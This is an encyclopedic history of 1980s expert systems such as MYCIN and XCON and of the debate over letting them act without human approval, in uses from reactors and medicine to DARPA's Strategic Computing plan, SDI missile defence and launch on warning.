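# The 1980s debate on letting expert systems make decisions

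## How expert systems worked and what they could do by 1985

An expert system is a computer program that performs a narrow task usually done by a specialist, such as identifying the bacterium causing an infection or judging whether a hillside is worth drilling for ore. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the early 1980s large companies, the American military and the Japanese government were funding work on artificial intelligence. Most expert systems are knowledge-based systems, which keep the facts and rules about a subject separate from the procedure that reasons with them. A programmer can therefore add a rule about bacteria without changing the reasoning procedure.

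Nearly all the early programs were consultation systems. A person typed in the details of a case, read the program's advice and decided what to do. During the 1980s some people proposed making the programs autonomous, so that their decisions would take effect without anyone's approval. Researchers, philosophers and lawyers disagreed about whether a machine should ever have such authority and what evidence could justify giving it. Part of their disagreement concerned how the programs reached their conclusions, and the medical program MYCIN was the standard example of this.

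### From rules to conclusions

MYCIN advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and, later, on meningitis. Edward Shortliffe began it at Stanford University in the early 1970s and described it in his 1976 book *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*. By the end of the decade it held roughly 500 production rules, which are if-then statements that give the conclusion to draw or the action to take when certain conditions hold. Under one rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (one of two classes distinguished by a dye test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

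The program worked backwards from its goal, which was to find out which organisms needed treatment and to choose drugs against them. This required identifying the organism, so the program gathered every rule whose "then" part concerned identity and tried them one at a time. The *Bacteroides* rule needed three facts (stain, shape, growth without oxygen), and each fact became a new goal. If a laboratory would normally report the fact, the program printed a question for the doctor. Otherwise it tried the rules that could establish the fact, and printed a question if none could. If the organism was Gram-positive, the *Bacteroides* rule failed at its first condition and the program went on to the next rule. It kept trying rules even after one succeeded, because several weak pieces of evidence might add up to a strong one.

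MYCIN also used this chain of goals to explain its reasoning. A doctor who wondered why the program had asked a question could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was working on, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion that the answer might support. Each further WHY displayed the next goal up the chain, towards the top. To trace the reasoning back from a conclusion, the doctor could use HOW, and the program would list the rules that had produced that conclusion. Both commands let the doctor see which rules the program had applied and object to any of them.

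But the display gave no reason for the rule itself. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's successors at Stanford, pointed out in 1983 that one MYCIN rule barred tetracycline for children under eight, but the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. In *Expert Systems*, a review based on actual projects, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) called MYCIN a "shallow" system for a similar reason. Its rules linked symptoms to diseases, but it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures.

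The number in the rule is a certainty factor, which runs from -1, for a conclusion that the evidence rules out, to 1, for one that it establishes. The specialists set the 0.6 in the *Bacteroides* rule on the assumption that all three conditions were certain. Often they were not, and a doctor could report the rod shape, for instance, at only 0.8. MYCIN then multiplied the certainty of the weakest condition by the rule's own factor, so conditions at 1, 0.8 and 1 gave the conclusion 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the weakest condition was at 0.2 or less, the program ignored the rule.

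When two rules supported the same conclusion, with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 - a).

The first rule leaves a gap of 1 - a between the conclusion and full certainty, and the second rule closes a fraction b of that gap. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A third rule at 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which never exceeds 1 however many rules support the conclusion.

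The formula treats the two rules as separate evidence. If both rest on the same laboratory finding, it counts that finding twice, and the people who wrote the rules had to prevent this by putting related findings into a single rule. A certainty factor is also not a frequency, so a conclusion at 0.8 does not mean that 80 out of 100 such patients have the organism. If the program had been allowed to act whenever its certainty passed 0.8, its error rate would therefore have been unknown unless somebody measured it.

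### Prototypes and systems in use

The best-known systems of the period differed a good deal in how far they had travelled from the laboratory.

| System | Task | Position around 1985 | Who acted on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL (Stanford, from 1965) | Working out the structure of molecules from instrument readings | Research tool for chemists | The chemist |
| MYCIN (Stanford, from the early 1970s) | Identifying infections and choosing antibiotics | Research prototype, never in routine care | Nobody, outside trials |
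| INTERNIST-1 (Pittsburgh, 1970s) | Diagnosis across internal medicine | Research prototype | Nobody, outside trials |
| PROSPECTOR (SRI International, 1970s) | Judging sites for mineral deposits | Research prototype with field trials | Exploration geologists |
| ONCOCIN (Stanford) | Managing cancer chemotherapy | In use at a Stanford clinic from 1981 | The treating doctor |
| Dipmeter Advisor (Schlumberger) | Interpreting measurements from oil wells | Rebuilt for analysts in 1983 | The analyst |
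| XCON, or R1 (Digital Equipment) | Configuring computer orders | In regular use from January 1980 | Assembly technicians |

DENDRAL, the oldest of the systems, drew on the most distinguished experts, including Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, and Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry. Bobrow and colleagues add that the work also took up the time of several professional chemists. The program generated candidate structures for a molecule and tested them against mass spectrometry readings. Chemistry textbooks showed how to interpret such readings but did not explain how to list every possible molecule systematically, so the builders had to develop new mathematics to do it.

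INTERNIST-1 was the broadest of the medical programs. Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers described it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982, when it covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,500 signs, symptoms and test results. They judged it not yet reliable enough for clinical use. MYCIN never entered routine care either, although it had done well in a blind comparison with Stanford doctors.

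PROSPECTOR produced the most famous success story, though popular accounts exaggerated it. In a trial at Mount Tolman in Washington State, where a mining company had already explored part of a molybdenum deposit, the program marked a further area as favourable, and drilling then found molybdenum there. The popular accounts called this a discovery worth $100 million, but no mine opened on the site. The trial is decent evidence that the program could extend a geologist's reading of a known deposit, which is a smaller achievement than finding a new one.

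The systems that reached daily use had builders who paid attention to the users. ONCOCIN's screen imitated the paper form that the clinic's doctors already filled in, including the outline of a human figure for marking sites on the body. At Schlumberger, an oil-services company, the first version of the Dipmeter Advisor, ready for testing in 1980, was so slow that it held experts up. Bobrow and colleagues reported that the user interface took up 42 percent of the memory in the second version, compared with 30 percent for the knowledge base and the reasoning procedure together. Neither program made the decisions, since a doctor still ordered the chemotherapy when using ONCOCIN and an analyst still signed off the Dipmeter Advisor's interpretation.

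### XCON and the people who checked it

XCON may have been the exception. Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest American computer makers of the time, let customers choose their machines part by part, so most orders were unique. A typical system had about 90 components. Employees called technical editors read each order, found the parts that were missing or incompatible, and wrote assembly instructions. Their work had become a bottleneck, Stephen Polit of Digital recalled in *R1 And Beyond*, and several attempts to automate it with ordinary programming had failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University took on the problem. He called his program R1, and Digital renamed it XCON.

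XCON reasoned forwards, from the order to the finished layout. At each step it compared its rules with a description of the order and the partly built configuration, chose one rule that matched, and applied it. If two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, it chose the special case. A typical rule applied when XCON was placing circuit boards, had picked one that connects terminals, and had found enough free slots of the right kind. The rule then made XCON check that the cabinet had panel space for that board. An order took about 1,000 such steps. XCON almost never had to undo a step, because at each point it had enough knowledge to choose a correct next one. It also did not need certainty factors, because a board either fits a slot or does not.

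In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott counted about 250 rules in the April 1979 prototype of R1/XCon and 750 that September. A rewrite cut the number to 500, but it had grown to 850 by December 1980. Polit gave a figure of 2,500 a few years later, when the program was configuring every VAX-11 computer that Digital built in the United States. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, it had about 3,500 rules, had taken more than 50 person-years of labour, and handled over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. They had also heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. Writers most often repeat the figures of 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent and savings of $25 million a year. Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives all three, but it is a second-hand source, and the savings in particular are an estimate.

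At first, people checked all of XCON's work. In October and November 1979, six experts reviewed its output for 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked out. The developers corrected the program after every ten orders, so it improved during the test. Digital concluded that XCON was good enough for regular use. Even then, the technical editor for that model of computer acted as the program's "supervisor", reading each diagram and passing only the correct ones to the technicians who assembled the machines.

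The supervision turned out to be necessary. McDermott reports that from May to December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes. Three were faults in the system itself: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules and missing rules. The other two were errors in the data people had typed in and misunderstandings by the person who filed the report. This rough division suggests that XCON's own faults caused errors in about a quarter of all orders, whereas people at Digital had expected at least 90 percent to come out right. The 50 test orders had been too small a sample of what customers could ask for.

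One dispute was about XCON's authority more than its accuracy. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added whatever was missing, as its designers had intended. In July 1980 a plant manager complained. When his plant received an incomplete order, it built what it could and telephoned the customer to ask whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. XCON's diagrams showed only the completed order, so they were no use for this. Its developers changed it to configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that lacked something it needed, which returned the choice of what to add to the people who could ask the customer.

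By the mid-1980s the checking had evidently become lighter. Bobrow and colleagues write that the technical editors now spent their time on the interesting problems and no longer did the repetitive daily work, which suggests that routine orders went through with little or no review. They also call XCON a tool that amplified the editors' abilities, and neither that passage nor Polit gives a figure for how many diagrams an editor still read. Digital most likely did delegate the ordinary cases, but gradually, after a long period in which a person had read everything. It could take that risk because a bad configuration meant a delay while the plant waited for parts, and the plant's own technicians were likely to discover the error when they assembled the machine. Mistakes in medicine or missile warning usually do more harm before anyone discovers them.

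### What researchers thought of the field

Many people in artificial intelligence believed that outsiders expected far too much of them. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on the subject, held in August 1984 at their national association's conference in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the builder of XCON) opened with a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon its national computing project, the start-up companies would go under, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but people in the field were nervous.

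Roger Schank, also of Yale, told of a property developer who wanted to fill an industrial park with expert-system companies. The developer believed that such a program contained everything a person knows. When Schank said nobody yet knew how to do that, the developer replied that that was what an expert system was. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University objected to a belief within the field that simple designs could do anything if they ran 30,000 rules instead of a few hundred. Ronald Ohlander, from the Pentagon's research agency, was calmer, expecting many failures but enough successes to keep the funding coming.

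Then someone in the audience asked for the name of any expert system from the previous five years, other than R1, that was an operational success, adding, "I don't see any." John McDermott, a panelist, listed several, including a drilling adviser and a program that Digital's sales staff had begun to use. He conceded that he did not know how regularly people used the ones outside Digital or how much money those systems saved. The exchange is better evidence of the state of the art in 1984 than the lists of dozens of systems then in circulation, because McDermott had built R1, the leading success, and could not vouch for many others.

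John McDermott was the least worried of the speakers. He thought that people who discovered that expert systems make mistakes, as experts do, would become better informed rather than turn against the technology. The history of his own program, XCON, only partly supports this view. XCON survived its bad months in 1980, but Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital almost cancelled it three times, because the words "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert and the prototype kept making errors.

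Daniel Bobrow, Sanjay Mittal and Mark Stefik had built expert systems at Xerox, and their 1986 review is probably the most useful assessment by people in the field. It examines three projects they considered successful: XCON, the Dipmeter Advisor, and Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path of a copier. Pride had found flaws in a real design and proposed a better one, but its builders intended it as an assistant to designers because they believed it would always lack some design knowledge. As a rule of thumb drawn from these cases, the three reviewers suggested that a suitable task is valuable, bounded and routine, requires a lot of knowledge, and takes an expert an hour or two. They advised against tasks that depend on common sense, complicated relations of cause and time, or understanding what people intend.

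They also saw that the hard part of building an expert system was getting the specification, the statement of what the program must do, right. Ordinary software engineering had methods for checking that a program met its specification, but it did not address this difficulty. Builders usually found out what the specification should have contained by watching the program fail. The Dipmeter team, for example, learned late in the project that the specialist who had supplied its first rules worked very differently from many of his colleagues.

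### Brittleness

Bobrow and colleagues remark in passing that a system like MYCIN often contains no statement of the limits of its knowledge. The result is usually called brittleness, meaning that the system fails badly and without warning on cases just outside those its builders foresaw. A human specialist will often notice that a case is unfamiliar, while a rule-based program applies whichever rules match.

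John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, published the standard example of an expert system lacking common sense in his 1984 paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would be dead by then, because cholera kills through fluid loss, often within days or even hours. MYCIN had rules about which drugs act on which organisms, but none about what happens to a patient while the drug is working.

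The example is partly unfair, because MYCIN's builders had designed it for blood infections and meningitis, not cholera. But the program gave no sign that the case was outside its subject, and its bad advice would have looked just like its good advice. McCarthy added that this need not cause harm in practice, because the doctor would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it.

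### Two panels in Los Angeles

At the Austin panel, Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, also told researchers that the public's fears were as strong as the inflated hopes. He said the field should take some kind of position on the human effects of its work, much as people expected physicists to care about arms control. Two panels took up similar questions a year later, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI-85) in Los Angeles in August 1985.

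One panel, "Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?", asked what limits, if any, the rule-based approach would run into. Its members were Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist known for early work on programs that handle English; Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had worked on MYCIN; Stuart Dreyfus, a specialist in operations research at Berkeley; and Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox. The proceedings gave the panel a single page. *AI Magazine* printed the discussion in 1989, with abstracts that wrongly place the event in that year. The contents list for *9th IJCAI 1985* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, confirms that the panel took place in 1985.

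The other panel, "Artificial Intelligence and Legal Responsibility", asked who should be responsible for what an intelligent program does, and whether the program itself ever could be. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, wrote the introductory paper. Two lawyers contributed, Marshal Willick on whether courts might come to recognise computers as persons and Jay Bloom Becker on computer crime. Yorick Wilks, who worked on language processing, contributed "Responsible Computers?". Henry Thompson of Edinburgh University wrote about "empowerment", his term for formally authorising a machine to make decisions unsupervised, and asked what a machine would need to have before anyone should empower it.

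## Proposals to let systems act without human approval

The most direct way to make a consultation system autonomous was to remove a person from an existing control loop. Thompson (1985) described how this would work in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*. Instruments sense the state of a reactor or a patient, someone decides what to do, and someone acts. If a computer already does the sensing and can make the decision, engineers need only connect its output to the valve, the pump or the missile.

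Thompson thought systems might fairly soon act without human approval in three areas: the control of nuclear reactors, experimental diagnosis and treatment of disease, and the command of nuclear weapons. He added that outsiders did not know how automatic nuclear command already was. He imagined machines later driving buses and administering justice. He opposed all these uses because he believed no test could establish that a narrow system was competent to act alone. His list is still a good guide to the proposals of the time, some of which were funded programmes and some little more than fears.

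### Reactors and hospital wards

Machines in nuclear power stations had long acted without human approval. A reactor's protection system automatically inserts the control rods to stop the chain reaction whenever a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit. At the Pickering station in Ontario, which opened in 1971, digital computers also adjusted the reactors' power from moment to moment. This equipment did fixed calculations on a few measured quantities.

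The expert systems for reactors only advised the operators. William Nelson of EG&G Idaho, a government contractor, described one called REACTOR in 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island. REACTOR compared instrument readings with the patterns typical of known accidents, displayed the most likely accident and suggested a response, but the operators worked the controls. Thompson's step would have connected a program of this kind to the controls. He did not name a plant where anyone planned to do this.

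Hospitals had a similar division between systems that advised staff and systems that acted on their own. Lawrence Fagan's Ventilator Manager, which grew out of the MYCIN work at Stanford in the late 1970s, took readings automatically from patients on breathing machines. It used rules to work out each patient's stage of treatment and printed suggestions, and the staff changed the settings. Louis Sheppard's group at the University of Alabama in Birmingham used a computer to control a drug after heart surgery. The computer measured the patient's blood pressure and adjusted a pump delivering a drug that lowers it. The Biostator, a bedside machine that Miles Laboratories introduced in 1977, measured blood sugar and delivered insulin automatically.

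The medical machines that acted without approval were simple controllers. Each kept one main measurement within range, and a nurse could stop the pump. Expert systems, whose rules came from specialists, made more complicated judgements, but their builders left the action to the staff. Closing Thompson's loop in medicine meant giving expert systems the authority to act, which only the simple controllers had.

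### DARPA's Strategic Computing plan

The largest military proposal came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In *Strategic Computing*, a plan dated 28 October 1983, the agency asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years. According to War on the Rocks, a defence website, actual spending between 1983 and 1993 was more than $1 billion.

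Much of the money was for chips, new kinds of computer and research on vision and speech. But DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that a "technology base" would mean little to people outside computing, according to a Good Science Project account that draws on the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. He wanted the plan to state what a commander in the field would get, and when. DARPA therefore chose three applications to demonstrate the technology and force its development.

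| Application | What the machine would do by itself | What a person would decide | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Plan a route of up to 50 km across country, drive it, identify targets and report them | The destination and the mission | 6,500 rules for navigation |
| Pilot's associate | Carry out routine tasks, and other actions that the pilot had arranged in advance | Tactics and strategy | Several thousand rules just to monitor the basic flight systems |
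| Battle management for an aircraft carrier group | Interpret the enemy's intentions, generate and simulate options, write and distribute the battle plan | Which option to adopt | About 20,000 rules |

All three were far beyond existing systems. By DARPA's own figures, expert systems then averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, while the vehicle would have to apply 7,000 a second as it drove at up to 60 km an hour. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. In 1986, even XCON had only about half as many rules as the vehicle would need.

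DARPA's case for spending the money began with a radar failure. It reported that during a recent conflict, aircraft approached a computer-controlled radar in groups of four, then suddenly split up in four directions. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. The troops could see what was wrong but could not correct the program. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and have it flown out, which took several days. DARPA expected expert systems to solve this problem because users could change the rules quickly and ask the program to explain its reasoning.

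That argument supports making a program easier for people to correct, but it does not by itself support letting the program act alone. DARPA went further and expected the new machines to perform complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy". It planned to demonstrate a reconnaissance vehicle, but it also named weapons delivery as a possible mission for such vehicles and imagined autonomous land, sea and air craft carrying out attacks. DARPA also listed common sense among the things expert systems could already codify, a claim that McCarthy contradicted the following year with his cholera example.

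The other two applications left more to people. The pilot's associate might, for example, adjust the controls automatically after damage to a wing if the pilot had told it to. DARPA insisted that it would complement the pilot. The battle management system would present options to a commander, but it would have considerable influence over the choice because it would generate the options, predict the outcome of each and rank them. After every phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules based on the results.

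DARPA said that defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". In the same passage, it conceded that the factors affecting the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. It also reported that commanders were worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules about opening fire might change quickly.

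### The critics of the plan

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman singled out this passage in an assessment for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group opposed to relying on computers for nuclear decisions. The assessment appeared in the *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it that spring. Smith was the Xerox researcher who sat on the IJCAI-85 panel about the limits of expert systems.

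Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to the reasoning that led from faster wars to automatic decisions, not to artificial intelligence or military projects as such. As they restated it, faster battles push commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers cannot deal with surprises, so commanders have to fall back on people. People cannot keep up without computers, so the country needs better computers. The critics thought this overlooked the possibility that nobody could make reliable decisions under such conditions, "with computers or with humans", in which case a more capable machine would only make everyone feel safer than they were.

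They doubted in any case that the machine would be capable enough. A person giving a friend directions to a house, they wrote, does not need to explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. The friend will draw on general experience, and nobody can list in advance which parts of it will matter. They believed that attempts to write common sense down as rules failed for this reason, and that any expert system would therefore react strangely to unexpected events. DARPA itself had said that war was becoming less predictable.

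The three critics also blamed their own profession. Researchers had promised fully automatic translation in the 1950s and had not delivered it. The critics wrote that when a program failed to "understand" or "reason" in the ordinary sense, researchers tended to redefine the words to fit what the program did. Officials who took the words literally expected too much.

This was a strong attack on the plan's reasoning, but it somewhat overstated what DARPA proposed to build. The critics read the passage on missile defence as a commitment to automatic control of strategic weapons, whereas DARPA presented it as an example of a projected military need. None of the three applications would have controlled a nuclear weapon. However, DARPA did write that the technology developed for the carrier group would also support missile defence, so the critics had grounds for making the connection.

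Pentagon officials told Congress that people and computers would collaborate in controlling complex weapons. This was a fair answer for the pilot's associate and the carrier system, but not for the vehicles that DARPA hoped would attack by themselves, or for a defence that would act too fast for people to take part. DARPA also defended the programme more broadly, arguing that better weapons against massed forces would make a major war less likely. Critics replied that earlier attempts to gain superiority through technology had produced the dangerous situation both sides were now in.

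Progress was slower than either side's language suggested. Baumann (1986), in *Expert Systems Workshop*, recorded what DARPA's researchers demonstrated in California that April. Ohio State University had a prototype that helped plan air raids by choosing a type of aircraft and its weapons, and a company showed a program that helped the dispatcher of a trucking firm. Both programs advised a human planner, and most of the remaining work was on tools for building expert systems. John Mallery, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion about programs meant to support diplomats and their governments. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1994), a paper first presented in 1988, he hoped that such programs would improve research, but he found none ready for practical decisions and called the use of artificial intelligence in critical areas of defence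 "ill-advised".

### Missile defence and the president

President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles in March 1983. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. One of its aims was to hit Soviet missiles during the few minutes when their engines were still burning, before each could release its warheads.

In April 1984 senators asked who would give the order. The presidential science adviser George Keyworth, the head of SDI, General James Abrahamson, and Cooper acknowledged that there might be no time for a decision in the White House and that a computer might have to make it. Ornstein and colleagues quoted the exchange from the *Los Angeles Times*. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the *Star Wars* films, for president, and asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision-making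 process. Keyworth replied that he certainly had not.

Senator Joseph Biden wanted to know whether a mistake could provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack. He began by supposing that the president himself made one. Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

Cooper's remark was careless, and it is hard to know how seriously he meant it. The officials' admission matters more, because they conceded that the weapon could not work if a president had to approve its use. But the proposed lasers were meant to destroy missiles in flight, so a false alarm would not have fired a nuclear weapon at anybody.

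### Parnas and the software for Star Wars

In June 1985, David Parnas, a prominent software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from SDI's panel on the computing the program would need. He explained why in eight short papers, which *American Scientist* published that September. The electronic digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* carried the argument that followed almost as it happened (Neumann, 1985).

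Parnas argued that nobody could know that the program worked, though newspapers reported him as saying it was impossible to write. His reasoning was partly mathematical. An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under the loads in between, because its behaviour changes smoothly. A program's behaviour can change abruptly, since a tiny difference in the input may send it down a different branch. A complete description of what a large program does is therefore enormous, and success on one set of inputs is weak evidence that the program will work on another.

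Parnas's other reason was that the builders of SDI could not know what decoys and tactics the Soviet Union would use, so a program that matched its specification perfectly might still fail in an attack. Developers of ordinary software correct such failures as they appear in use, as they did with XCON. A realistic trial of SDI would have required a nuclear attack, which would have been over before anyone could repair the program.

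John McCarthy answered in August, shortly before IJCAI-85. He complained that opponents of SDI were invoking computer science to claim an authority it did not give them. He wrote that no accepted principle allowed anyone to conclude that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. He argued that nobody could say how hard the software would be because the defence had not been physically designed yet, and that new methods of simulation and proof might help to verify it. McCarthy took no position on whether SDI was feasible, though he hoped it would work. He suspected that many of its critics simply disliked American defence policy.

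Parnas replied that McCarthy had not read the papers he was criticising. Parnas was right that his own claim was weaker than the one McCarthy had attacked. McCarthy's point about proof and simulation still held, at least on whether a program meets its specification, but it did not address Parnas's worry that the specification itself would be wrong.

Martin Moore, who wrote software for the missile range at Cape Canaveral, had a more practical objection. His program supplied the commands to destroy a missile that veered towards a populated area. Nobody had ever fully tested it, because that would have meant deliberately blowing up a missile. A failure to destroy a stray missile could kill thousands, and a false command could destroy a space shuttle. Even so, Moore judged the risk acceptably low, because good engineers had used established methods for making software reliable. He expected some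 system to eventually have life-and-death authority over the whole planet, and he feared that if the best people refused to work on it, second-rate people would build it.

Moore was right that society already depended on systems it could not fully test, but his example was a much easier problem than SDI. The range staff knew which missile they were launching and where it was supposed to go, and no adversary was trying to deceive them.

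Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day that August with the panel Parnas had left, reported in Neumann's digest that its members accepted Parnas's assessment of the design then on paper. They agreed that present techniques could not produce its software, and neither could artificial intelligence, automatic programming and proof methods combined. They hoped to change the problem into one that could be solved. Their confidence came partly from the money involved, since the satellite launches alone would cost more than $500 billion. Major Simon Worden, an SDI official, put his hope in artificial intelligence instead, saying it would have to write and debug the software because no human programmer could.

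Several of the ideas Horning heard would have increased the machines' authority. For example, each satellite could act on its own and treat messages from elsewhere as hints. Someone suggested that the job might be easier than writing software for a bank, partly because few people would be in the loop. The members also argued that as long as the system controlled no nuclear weapons, the worst it could do if it malfunctioned was to shoot down an innocent launch or a satellite. This distinction is reasonable in peacetime, but during a crisis, destroying a satellite might have provoked the attack that Biden had asked about.

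Horning would not have accepted responsibility for the software, but he could not rule out that some program might control a missile defence in the 1990s, depending on how much people demanded of it. He predicted that the builders would sacrifice reliability first, because it is harder to see than other qualities before a system enters service and probably the hardest to add afterwards.

### The case for launch on warning

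Launch on warning is much more dangerous, because the response is a nuclear attack. A country using this strategy fires its missiles when its sensors indicate that enemy missiles are coming, before any warhead has exploded. The alternative is to absorb the attack and then retaliate. According to the National Security Archive (2019), launch on warning has been part of American war planning since the late 1970s, and officials inside the government often criticised it.

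The case for launching on warning of an attack rested on the accuracy of missiles. By the 1980s each side feared that the other could destroy its land-based missiles in their silos. Borning (1987) explained in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that if a country launched on warning, the attacker's warheads would explode on empty silos. An enemy who expected this would have less to gain by attacking. Missiles on submarines at sea did not face the same threat.

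A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Satellites could detect its burning engine within seconds, but computers needed minutes to process the data. Ground radar picked up the missile no later than about halfway through its flight. That left roughly 15 minutes to assess the attack, reach the president, obtain a decision, send the order and launch the American missiles from their silos. A missile from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. Thompson allowed eight minutes for deciding and launching, and doubted that any system, human or mechanical, could rationally be asked to do this in that time.

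Launch on warning therefore required computers, but a person could still give the order. Critics often treated relying on computers and letting them decide as the same thing. *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in the left-wing science magazine Science for the People, described a system that would leave the decision entirely to machines. American governments defended the ability to launch quickly, but no administration publicly proposed letting a computer fire nuclear missiles on its own. The more realistic fear was that a president with a few minutes to decide would have to rely almost entirely on what the computers reported.

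Borning also pointed out that a government that adopted the strategy would almost certainly switch it on only in a crisis, which amounts to admitting that it does not fully trust the warning system. It would then be relying on a system it doubted when it most needed to be careful.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The warning system had already produced serious false alarms, besides one that the rising moon caused in 1960. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the latest ones for the Senate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained that officers handled doubtful signals in three stages. First, a missile display conference brought together the duty officers at the command posts. If the threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference added more senior people. The third stage, a missile attack conference,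 would bring in the president.

First-stage conferences were common. In 1979 there were 78 about possible threats to North America, and there were 69 more in the first half of 1980. Thousands of others were routine. Only four events in those eighteen months reached the second stage, and none had ever reached the third. Two of the four involved real objects: an old rocket body falling out of orbit in October 1979, and one of four missiles launched from a submarine in Soviet training in March 1980, which seemed to be on a threatening course. The other two were caused by errors inside the system.

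On 9 November 1979 the computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado falsely showed a mass attack. Someone had loaded a tape simulating an attack while the computer was connected to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes, according to Borning, and ten fighter aircraft took off from bases in the United States and Canada.

The next error came at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. Screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more eighteen seconds later. The screens cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack as well. About 100 bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

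The cause was a faulty chip in a communications computer. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages formatted like a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The messages had none of the standard error checks, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers saw nothing wrong. They left the equipment as it was to find the fault, and on 6 June it happened again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, but within minutes the officers established that the data were false.

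On 3 June the officers doubted the attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers on the screens followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had been nowhere near nuclear war, and that the human part of the system had worked even though the electronic part had failed.

The evidence for human judgement is good but limited. A program could also have compared the screens with the sensors. Before the chip failed, the Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officers to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, and only afterwards did it tell them to make that comparison first, under most conditions. The officers also did not rely on judgement alone. Borning pointed out that NORAD's procedures called for an independent set of sensors to confirm an attack, and that the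 alert procedures left people enough time to notice a computer error. The officers also had no reason to expect a war that night, and he thought they would be slower to dismiss such a warning during a crisis. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had realised that the data were false, and wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began with stray signals.

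### A lawsuit against the computer

In February 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, asking the courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime. Johnson came from London, and the arrival of American cruise missiles there had prompted him to sue. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported him.

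Johnson argued that launch on warning was unconstitutional for two reasons. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a launch on warning would begin a nuclear war before Congress could meet. The constitution also makes the president commander-in-chief, and Johnson claimed that the president would be handing his judgement over to a computer. At the Ninth Circuit hearing in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, said that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy but could not fix the second. She excluded missile defence from the complaint, which concerned only missiles meant to destroy targets in another country.

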